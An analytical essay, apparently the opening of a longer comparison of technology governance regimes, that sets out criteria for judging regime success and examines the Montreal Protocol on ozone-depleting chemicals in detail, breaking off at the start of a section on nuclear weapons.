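# Which technology governance regimes succeeded, why, and how advanced AI compares

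## What is compared, and how success is measured

Technology governance covers how governments, companies and scientists try to control a technology they consider dangerous. Modern attempts go back at least to the Hague conference of 1899, where states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Later attempts have dealt with poison gas, nuclear weapons, refrigerants, gene splicing and airliners, and similar proposals now exist for advanced AI. Some of these attempts changed what states and firms did for decades, while others failed at the first serious test.

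A governance regime is the set of rules, bodies and practices that governments, companies or scientists use to ban, limit, license or voluntarily hold back a technology. Levy, Young and Zürn, who surveyed research on environmental agreements, treat regimes as social institutions that influence the behaviour of states and their subjects, and they include both formal and informal principles. Including informal principles is useful because a moratorium among scientists can stop experiments even if it has no legal text.

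### Four kinds of regime

A ban forbids a technology or one use of it. A 1995 protocol, for example, forbids laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A treaty limit permits the technology but caps the amount. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let five naval powers keep battleships up to a fixed total tonnage. Under licensing, nobody may sell or operate the technology without an authority's approval, so an aircraft maker must wait for a regulator to certify a new airliner. Under self-governance, scientists restrict their own work without legal compulsion. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms) until they had assessed the risks.

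Success is measured differently for each type of regime. If a ban works, the banned activity doesn't happen, but it is hard to show that the ban is the reason. A treaty limit sets a number against which compliance can be measured. Licensing succeeds when accidents become rare while use of the technology keeps growing. Scientists usually intend a moratorium to be temporary, so its ending is not in itself a failure.

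### The eight conditions and how to code them

Eight conditions recur in explanations of why some regimes work. One is that there are few key actors, meaning states, companies or laboratories that could each defeat the regime's purpose by refusing to cooperate. Another is verifiability, which is how far others can tell, by inspection or from a distance, whether an actor keeps the rules. A third is the availability of a substitute, which is another way to get most of the benefit of the restricted technology at a bearable cost. A fourth is separability, which is whether a rule can clearly forbid the harmful use without giving up the useful ones.

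The other four concern interests and knowledge. Military value is the advantage in war or deterrence that a state gives up by accepting the restriction, and a regime should fare better where this is low. Industry support means that the established firms bound by the restriction back it or at least accept it. Great-power backing means that the strongest states of the time are willing to accept the rules themselves and to pay for or enforce them. Expert agreement means that the relevant specialists broadly agree on the harm and on what would reduce it.

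| Condition | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Ten or fewer | Eleven to fifty | More than fifty, or entry so cheap that nobody could list them |
| Verifiability | Others would probably detect a serious violation before the violator gained much from it | Others would detect only the largest violations, or would detect them late | A serious violation could go unnoticed for years |
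| Available substitutes | Substitutes for the main uses are in service or on sale | Substitutes cover some main uses, or exist only as prototypes | The main uses have no substitute |
| Separability | The line spares the main useful applications, and crossing it takes new and distinct steps | A line exists, but it sacrifices some valued uses or an actor can cross it quickly | The same equipment, material and knowledge serve both purposes up to the moment of use |
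| Low military value | No great power relies on the technology in its war plans | A great power has a use for it but has other means to the same end | A great power treats it as essential to war or deterrence |
| Industry support | Firms with most of the output back or accept the restriction | Firms split, or accept only a weakened version | Firms with most of the output oppose it |
| Great-power backing | The great powers that have the technology accept the rules, and at least one pays for or enforces them | Some stay outside, or they hold others to rules that they do not accept themselves, or nobody pays or enforces | Most stay outside or leave |
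| Expert agreement | Specialists broadly agree on the harm and on the remedy | They agree on the harm but not on the remedy | They dispute the harm itself |

The cut-offs of ten and fifty are conventions meant to help two readers count the same way. Three more rules have the same purpose. Each code describes the condition as it stood when the key actors decided whether to accept the regime, and a later change gets a second code with its own date. If the evidence fits two codes, the lower one applies. The outcome never counts as evidence for a condition, because inferring that a weapon had low military value from the fact that states gave it up assumes what the comparison should test. A regime that binds no firms gets no code for industry support.

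Apart from verifiability, which depends partly on inspection rights, none of the eight conditions describes how well a regime was designed. This is a real gap, since Oran Young, one of the founders of research on international regimes, holds that design often matters more than whether a problem is easy or hard. His *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011) cites the Atlantic tuna fisheries, where generally friendly states achieved poor results, and Antarctica, where rivals launched a successful regime at the height of the Cold War. Mitchell's *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* argues that nobody can compare the effects of two agreements accurately without close attention to the structure of the problems they address. The eight conditions mostly describe that structure and the politics around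 it, so they can show which regimes had an easier task but may miss a well-designed treaty that succeeded at a hard one.

In Young's reading of the environmental cases, a coalition of influential actors ready to push at the critical moments seems to matter more than a single dominant state, which is not necessary for success. The table's code for great-power backing therefore does not require any one state to lead.

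### Rules adopted, behaviour changed, harm reduced

When people call a regime successful, they may mean that its parties have adopted rules and set up the bodies to run them, that the relevant actors behave differently, or that the harm that prompted the regime has shrunk. Young calls these outputs, outcomes and problem solving, and he notes that the first two do not guarantee the third.

Oil pollution from tankers shows that rules can exist for decades with little effect on behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, recount that an international regime had limited discharges of oil at sea since 1954, yet until 1978 discharges still ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 negotiators required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can see. Owners fitted them almost without exception,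 although the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the certificate, and one day of detention cost an operator about $20,000. Whether the sea became cleaner has to be measured separately.

The third level matters most and is the hardest to observe. Helm and Sprinz give two reasons in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000): reliable data on the state of the environment are often lacking, and damage may persist long after behaviour has changed. They therefore use a quantity, such as emissions, that the rules affect and that causes the damage. Similar proxies for other technologies include the number of warheads, accidents per flight and experiments postponed. How well a proxy measures success depends on how closely it is linked to the harm.

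### Why compliance misleads

Compliance is the easiest thing to observe about a treaty. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school found that states mostly comply, with little threat of punishment. They concluded that violations usually result from vague wording, lack of administrative capacity or sudden economic change, and that advice and transparency remedy them better than sanctions do.

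Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the inference. They imagine a school board member who supported cuts to music education and wants to know whether the cuts did harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that her own district's orchestras switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore only mean that the agreements were easy to keep.

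Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In a simple model, two countries each levy a 100% tariff on the other's goods, and a treaty lowers both tariffs. Each country would do better by keeping its own tariff up while the other cuts, and this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefit as the agreed cut gets deeper. The prospect that the other will retaliate for some number of periods deters each country from cheating. With an interest rate of about 5% per period, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deep agreements therefore need strong enforcement, and states that will not supply it settle for shallow ones.

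The history of arms control gives the argument some support. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze land-based missile launchers at the existing number, plus those the Soviet Union was already building. The second allowed land-based missiles with multiple warheads to increase by 40% by 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, which was close to what both sides planned anyway. A government could comply perfectly with such a treaty while carrying out its existing programme. Downs and colleagues put the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in the same class, which is more contentious.

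A regime can be shallow even when experts agree on it. Scholars had praised the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution as the work of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share a view of a problem and its remedy and have access to policy-makers. Downs and colleagues object that the plan achieved consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and that pollution increased.

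Some evidence goes against this view. The START treaty cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40% without much enforcement machinery. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts may not have been as deep as they look, because the baseline is the behaviour of a Soviet political system that was disappearing at the time. The reply is fair, but it makes depth depend on a historical judgement that nobody can check directly. They also concede that their measure is crude, because even the best treaty will look shallow where little cooperation is possible. And they allow that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined; a cheap substitute, for example, can make a hard treaty easy.

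### The effectiveness score

Helm and Sprinz deal with the problem of small potential by adding an upper bound. Their effectiveness score is

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

AP is actual performance, meaning what the actors did, such as the percentage by which they cut emissions. NR is the no-regime counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the regime. CO is the collective optimum, meaning what a perfect regime would have achieved. The denominator is the whole improvement a regime could have made, and E is the share of it that the actual regime made. E normally lies between 0 and 1.

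Suppose countries cut their emissions by 35% under a regime, would have cut them by 10% without it, and the optimum was 60%. Then E = (35 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 25/50 = 0.5. Now suppose they would have cut emissions by 25% without the regime, because a cleaner fuel had become cheap. E falls to 10/35, or about 0.29. The two calculations differ only in what would have happened without the regime, which no one can observe. If the treaty had required a 30% cut, an observer who looked only at compliance would have reported full success in both cases.

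The score is also known to be sensitive to measurement error when its two bounds, NR and CO, are close together. Each additional percentage point of actual performance raises E by 1/(CO − NR), which is 0.02 in the first calculation and about 0.03 in the second. This figure grows without limit as the bounds approach each other, so a tiny measurement error can move the score from one end of the scale to the other.

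Helm and Sprinz argue that treaty targets cannot serve as the upper bound because the parties choose them, so a regime with a weak target would score highly for meeting it. Compliance figures also omit states that never signed, even though those states pollute and a regime may influence them too.

They tested the method on two European agreements against acid rain. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its parties to cut sulphur emissions to at least 30% below the 1980 level by 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required that nitrogen oxide emissions in 1994 not exceed those of 1987.

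Helm and Sprinz based the lower bound on expert estimates. In ten countries, research teams interviewed at least one senior expert each from government, environmental organisations and academia, and asked by what percentage the country would have cut its sulphur emissions without the regime. A specialist on the whole convention answered the same question for all 25 countries, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers where they differed. For nitrogen oxides, they had only the specialist's estimates.

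They calculated the upper bound from the lower one. Without a regime, a self-interested government cuts emissions until the cost of the next tonne equals the damage which that tonne does at home. In symbols, for country i,

MC(i) = t(i,i) × MD(i)

where MC is the marginal cost of abatement, t(i,i) the share of the country's emissions that falls on its own territory, and MD the marginal damage there. Estimates of abatement costs and wind-borne transport already existed. Given the experts' figure for the no-regime cut, the equation therefore yields the one unknown, the value that each government placed on avoiding damage. At the collective optimum each country also counts what its emissions do to its neighbours:

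MC(i) = the sum over all countries j of t(i,j) × MD(j)

Helm and Sprinz solved this second condition for all countries at once. Their main version assumes that damage rises with the square of the pollution above the level an ecosystem can tolerate, and an alternative version assumes that it rises linearly.

| Pollutant and period | NR | AP | CO | E | E with linear damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
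| Sulphur dioxide, 1980–1993 | 41% | 49% | 62% | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 1987–1994 | 11% | 14% | 21% | 0.31 | 0.11 |

By these estimates, sulphur emissions would have fallen by 41% without the regime, compared with the actual fall of 49%. Even 41% is more than the 30% the treaty required. But a treaty's depth when it is signed is separate from its eventual effect, so the estimates don't show that the treaty looked shallow in 1985. The experts made them with hindsight and allowed for the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe after 1989, which no negotiator had foreseen.

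Scores for individual countries vary far more than the overall scores. The United Kingdom would have cut its sulphur emissions by 29% without the regime and actually cut them by 35%. The optimum was 71%, so it scored 0.14. Denmark scored 0.55, and Austria and Sweden did more than the optimum required. Helm and Sprinz warn that high scores in Central and Eastern Europe may partly reflect overestimates of abatement costs there. Changing only the damage curve lowers the nitrogen score from 0.31 to 0.11, and no data existed to show which curve was right.

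### The dispute over the two bounds

In *Inferences and Indices*, Young (2001) judged the results of efforts to build such measures modest, though not trivial, and objected that both bounds of this measure are guesses. The lower bound relies on a game-theoretic equilibrium in which every state acts alone, but some games have several equilibria. States often coordinate a little even without a regime, so the method risks crediting the regime with cooperation that would have happened anyway. It also leaves out population, economic growth and new technology, all of which affect emissions. The upper bound is disputed because people disagree about what is optimal. A result that balances costs and benefits in an economist's view may breach a threshold that a scientist considers safe. A regime could also score well on its chosen quantity and still do more harm than good through side effects that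 the score omits.

Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal replied to Young in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003). They granted that a game may have several equilibria and that no model includes every relevant factor, but said this is true of every theory in political science and that Young had offered no better one. In the acid-rain study, the lower bound came from experts who knew how much states had cooperated beforehand, so the charge that it assumed no prior cooperation fails. Their main argument is that two estimates with errors of about the same size can still show which regime did better, or whether one regime improved after its rules changed, even when both absolute values are wrong.

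In *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, Young (2003) remained unconvinced that a faulty measure is better than none. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) replied in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* that the Oslo-Potsdam score is imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. They added that the alternatives mostly measure whether a regime made a difference, not how close it came to solving the problem. In a 2011 review, Young included the score's formula and called it "conceptually attractive but hard to operationalize".

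The argument from similar errors is the best part of the defence, but it only works for closely related cases. Estimates for two pollutants under one convention may well have similar errors when the same kind of expert answers the same question, but estimates for a refrigerant and a nuclear weapon will not. Young's objection still doesn't refute the logic of the score, because anyone who claims that a regime worked has already assumed something about what would have happened without it. The formula states that assumption as a number, which a critic can change to see how the result changes.

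### Grading bans and moratoria

Nobody can fill in the formula for most arms bans and laboratory moratoria. Emissions can be measured in tonnes and have known abatement costs, but the use of a banned weapon is a rare event, and thirty years without it may reflect the ban, fear of retaliation or the weapon's poor performance. Strategists also disagree about the optimum for nuclear weapons, since some think a world with none would be less stable than one with a few. For moratoria, the postponed experiments may have been harmless. The no-regime outcome would then equal the optimum, making the denominator zero and the score undefined.

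Regimes can still be ranked, even without measuring the distance between them. Hovi and colleagues describe a version of their own approach, by Edward Miles and others, that uses ordinal grades to judge separately how much changed because of the regime and how close the result came to the best available. In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young compared two databases built by broadly similar coding and found that regimes do make a difference. The grades below use the same two criteria and cover every case, including those that have a numerical score.

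| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| High | Most key actors changed their behaviour because of the regime, for ten years or for the full term of a temporary measure, and little avoidable harm remains |
| Moderate | Most key actors changed their behaviour because of the regime, but the change has not lasted that long or much avoidable harm remains |
| Low | The parties adopted rules, but the change was small, brief, confined to a few key actors or likely to have happened anyway |
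| None | Key actors never accepted the rules, ignored them or abandoned them, and the harm went on as before |

Saying that an outcome happened "because of the regime" requires at least one of three kinds of evidence. The first is records showing that an actor stopped or shelved a programme because of the rules. The second is a sharp change in behaviour when the rules took effect, with no shift in prices or technology to explain it. The third is a difference in behaviour between actors bound by the rules and similar actors outside them. A regime without any of this evidence cannot rank above low, however few violations anyone has found.

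Each grade is also dated, because a regime's effectiveness can change. Young cites the agreement on North Pacific fur seals, which worked for a time and then collapsed, and the European air-pollution regime, which began slowly and grew more effective.

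## Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers put them into refrigerators from the 1930s, and later into spray cans, insulating foam and the fluids that clean circuit boards. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. The gases therefore drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then attacks ozone in two steps:

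Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Stratospheric ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. If Molina and Rowland were right, spray cans used in one country would harm people everywhere for decades.

### From hypothesis to treaty

Before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFC propellants in nearly all of them. The European Community did less, asking for a 30% cut in aerosol use and capping production capacity that its factories were not fully using. World CFC production fell for a few years, then rose again as demand grew for foams, refrigeration and solvents.

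In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and share information but set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third, an "ozone hole" that no model had predicted.

The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level by 1993 and 50% by 1998. The parties agreed to phase out chemicals completely only at later meetings. The dates below are for industrial countries.

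| Year and place | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1990, London | CFCs to end by 2000; two solvents added; a fund for developing countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | CFCs to end by 1996 and halons (fire-fighting gases) by 1994; methyl bromide and the first CFC replacements, HCFCs, added |
| 1997, Montreal | Licences for all imports and exports |
| 2007, Montreal | End of HCFCs brought forward by ten years |
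| 2016, Kigali | Large cuts in HFCs, the next generation of replacements |

HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the Kigali Amendment uses an ozone treaty to slow climate change. It entered into force in 2019, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

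### How the rules work

The treaty sets separate limits on each party's production and consumption, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Customs records can therefore be checked against factory records. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to meet each target.

Changing the dates is easy by the standards of international law. Once a chemical is on the list, the parties can tighten its schedule by a decision called an adjustment. They try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of both the developing and the industrial countries. The decision binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification, including those that voted against it. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. Through adjustments, the parties were able to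 replace the 50% cut in CFCs agreed in 1987 with a complete phase-out by 1996.

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 donors promised $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if China and India joined, which both did. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, but the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that $335 million of this is unspent money from earlier years.

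The fourth element is a restriction on trade. Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals, or products such as refrigerators that contain them, with a country outside the treaty unless that country can show that it follows the rules anyway.

### Why joining paid

The economist Scott Barrett asked, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) and earlier papers, why any state would join a treaty to protect the ozone layer when it could benefit without joining. He calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

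In a model of 100 identical countries, cutting emissions costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country will cut alone, although each would end up 96.5 better off if all did. A group of four will cut, because each member then receives 4 for a cost of 3.5. If one of them leaves, the other three stop cutting, since 3 is less than 3.5, and the leaver gets nothing, so all four stay. In a group of five, a member that leaves still receives 4 from the others and bears no cost, which is more than the net 1.5 it had as a member. The agreement is therefore stable at only four countries.

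A ban on trade between members and outsiders changes the calculation. Suppose joining now costs a country 20 after counting its own share of the benefit, and trade with each partner is worth 1. If 60 of the 100 other countries have joined, it gets 60 − 20 = 40 by joining and 40 by staying out. With fewer members it prefers to stay out, and with more it prefers to join. The model has two stable outcomes, with everyone out or everyone in, so negotiators have to get membership past the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until at least eleven states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no early member risked being bound alone below the tipping point.

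The threat of a trade ban also has to be credible. Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them, but members had their own reason to refuse imports, because CFC factories might otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. Parties never had to use the ban on a large scale. The model predicts this if the threat works, but the same would be true if states had joined for the fund's money. China and India, which had called the 1987 terms unfair, joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties created the fund in London, so their joining doesn't show whether the threat or the money persuaded them.

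Neither may have been necessary for the richest countries. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. The estimated benefit if the United States acted alone was still about $1.4 trillion. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, found that many countries cut emissions in the late 1980s by more than the treaty required and that richer countries cut more, as one would expect if each was acting in its own interest. Both findings support the view of Downs and colleagues that the treaty was shallow.

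The treaty may have required little of the United States in 1987, but it changed a good deal in developing countries. Their CFC use kept rising into the mid-1990s, while industrial countries were closing their factories, and then fell towards zero by 2010, on the treaty's schedule. Both groups could buy the same substitutes, but developing countries had later legal deadlines and the fund's help.

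### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont dominated the CFC industry, making about a quarter of the world's supply in the mid-1980s. It had resisted limits for a decade. A Greenpeace campaign paper quotes DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975. In 1980 DuPont helped found an industry lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. It suspended research on substitutes when the Reagan administration took office and the threat of regulation receded. In September 1986, however, the Alliance accepted international limits on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont called for a limit on worldwide emissions.

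*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change to DuPont's economic interests, together with the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, and their profitability was falling. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) notes that the patents had expired in the 1940s, so any chemical firm could make CFCs. The likely replacements were harder to make and would sell for several times the price. No customer would pay that while cheap CFCs remained on sale, so only regulation could create a market for the replacements. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* adds that limits on supply would raise the price of the CFCs still being sold. It quotes a DuPont manager as saying that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".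 He was speaking some twenty years later, when the company was backing limits on HFCs, and such a late account is weak evidence of what DuPont's directors thought in 1986.

American producers faced a specific threat of regulation. The Clean Air Act obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to act if it expected harm to the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the agency in 1984, and the resulting timetable required it to decide on new rules in 1987. American producers had already lost their aerosol market in 1978, while their European rivals kept theirs. A second US-only rule would have repeated that loss in refrigeration and foam, whereas a treaty would bind the Europeans too.

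In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives more weight to this threat and to the scientific assessments of the mid-1980s than to expected profit. He doubts the story, popular in Europe at the time, that DuPont had a secret lead in substitutes. The company had largely dropped its research on them, and competitors such as ICI in Britain could make the same chemicals.

The events of March 1988 help to separate DuPont's motives. Early that month its chief executive refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. *Du Pont*, another campaign paper, reproduces the company's position that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone over the populated northern hemisphere had declined by 1.7 to 3% since 1969. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would end production.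 Its market share and expected profit cannot have changed much in three weeks, and Smith finds that its management stayed the same throughout. Commercial motives explain why DuPont could accept limits in 1986 and could afford to leave the business, but not why it decided to leave that month.

### Whether substitutes came first

The availability of substitutes varied by use. Spray cans had cheap alternatives before 1978, such as hydrocarbon propellants and simple pumps, and air conditioners already used HCFC-22. For car air conditioning and domestic refrigerators, chemists knew of a good candidate, HFC-134a, but nobody made it commercially and its toxicity tests were incomplete. DuPont said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation guaranteed a market. ICI and DuPont opened their first HFC-134a plants around 1990, after the Montreal Protocol provided that guarantee.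 Electronics firms had called CFC solvents irreplaceable, but in January 1988 AT&T presented a cleaner made partly from orange peel, and others soon learned to solder circuit boards so that they needed no cleaning.

Most of the candidate substitutes for CFCs existed in laboratories before the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty brought them to market. Falkner (2005) questions the simpler account in which regulation forced companies to develop the technology. Governments relied on the chemical companies to tell them what was feasible, so those companies influenced how far and how fast the rules could go. From 1989 the treaty's technical panels reduced this dependence somewhat, because they included engineers from firms that bought CFCs and wanted to know how to do without them.

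The Montreal Protocol also required industrial countries to phase out methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to sterilise soil, by 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate alternative, and the United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its baseline use. Ending those exemptions took roughly another decade. The institutions and most of the governments were the same as for CFCs, so the most likely explanations for the delay are the poor substitutes and the users' resistance.

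### Experts: consensus or framing

In *Introduction*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) set out the epistemic community as a general concept for studying cooperation between states, and he applied it to ozone the same year. In his account, a transnational group of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and gained influence over the offices that made the decisions. Above all, the group won over the United States and DuPont, and their shift changed everyone else's choices. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people Haas counted as members, including Molina, Rowland, Farman and the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick.

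Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), objects that the science was too unsettled to dictate a policy. In the years before the treaty, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16.5% in 1979 to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Scientists had not yet agreed on the cause of the Antarctic hole, and the negotiators formally left it out of their calculations. Aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine became public two weeks after the signing.

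Litfin mainly credits "knowledge brokers", officials who translated research into terms that suited a precautionary policy. Analysts at the Environmental Protection Agency shifted the discussion from disputed forecasts of ozone loss to the concentration of atmospheric chlorine, which everyone could calculate. Just to stop that concentration rising, the world would have to cut CFC emissions by about 85%. This measure made a deep cut look like the minimum, although the models had not changed.

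The bargaining fits Litfin's account better. The United States first sought a 95% cut, the Europeans preferred a freeze, and they settled on 50%, a figure that no scientific result supported. Haas also counts the chief negotiator as a member of the epistemic community, which weakens his claim because it partly defines the community by the policy it is supposed to explain. His thesis fits events after March 1988 better, when the evidence on chlorine was firm and governments moved within two years from halving CFCs to phasing them out.

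### Results

World production of CFCs exceeded a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s. The Ozone Secretariat now puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. Because the phase-out is nearly complete, the effectiveness score stays near 1 under almost any assumption about what would have happened without the regime.

In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?*, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) modelled an atmosphere in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In the model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Governments would surely have reacted long before then, so the result is better read as a measure of the danger than as a forecast. Using a much shorter projection, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone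 hole would already have been 40% larger by 2013.

Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000 relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The main volume of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

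Single years are a poor guide to this trend. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole, however, was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps cold air over Antarctica. Newman estimates that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 peak.

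The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, because negotiators assumed that this use would decline and that only 0.5% of the chemicals would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), a study in *Nature Communications* found that this use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, these emissions would delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. The study apparently starts from a later recovery date for those latitudes than the UN assessment does, so the seven-year delay is more useful than the 2073 date.

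### The CFC-11 violation

CFC-11 was the standard gas for blowing insulating foam, and by 2010 every party should have stopped making it for such uses. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen at a steady or increasing rate. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the concentration had been falling only half as fast as before.

Scientists can infer CFC-11 emissions from the amount in the atmosphere, which changes each year by new emissions minus natural destruction. CFC-11 has a known lifetime of roughly 50 years. If the decline slows while the rate of destruction stays the same, emissions must have risen. Montzka and colleagues estimated the rise at about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not plausibly explain such a sudden increase. The gap between concentrations in the Northern and Southern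 Hemispheres had widened, which indicated a northern source, and air samples from Hawaii suggested eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma with models of the wind. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The rest remained untraced because much of the world has no monitoring station close enough to detect its emissions.

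The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average, and emissions from eastern China had also fallen back. Exposure was enough to bring emissions down without sanctions from the parties. But China's official reports had shown nothing wrong, and the exposure came from research stations that no treaty inspector controlled, about six years after the cheating began.

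The air now also contains more HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, than countries' reports account for. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged voluntary data sharing, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

### The eight conditions in 1987 and 1992

Two dates are necessary because the key actors decided twice, first to limit CFCs and then to end them.

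| Condition | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Met | Met |
| Verifiability | Partly met | Partly met |
| Available substitutes | Partly met | Met |
| Separability | Partly met | Partly met |
| Low military value | Met | Partly met |
| Industry support | Partly met | Met |
| Great-power backing | Partly met | Met |
| Expert agreement | Partly met | Met |

The key actors were the United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union, plus China and India as future producers. Separability is rated only partly met because a list of named chemicals clearly defines what is controlled, but the controls covered refrigeration and other valued uses as well as trivial ones. Military value is the only rating that got worse. In 1987 negotiators planned only to freeze halons, which armed forces use to fight fires in tanks and aircraft, but in 1992 they agreed to end production,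 and the military had to rely on recycled stocks.

In 1987, only two of the eight conditions were fully met. Four conditions improved within five years, and the treaty helped improve at least three of them. It guaranteed a market for substitutes, which gave producers a reason to support the next step, and its fund helped bring China into the treaty.

The regime earns a high grade as of 2026. Industrial and developing countries made their cuts at different times, which is good evidence that the rules changed behaviour, and the change has lasted far longer than ten years. Most of the remaining damage comes from gases released before the cuts, and no treaty could now prevent it.

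## Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have far greater military importance than the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. The United States had already used two of them against Japanese cities before governments first tried to control them. In 1946 the Baruch Plan proposed international ownership of every dangerous nuclear plant, but it failed within months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 aimed to stop more states from getting the bomb, and most still do not have it. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own missiles by treaty, but the last of those limits expired in February 2026.

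### The Baruch Plan

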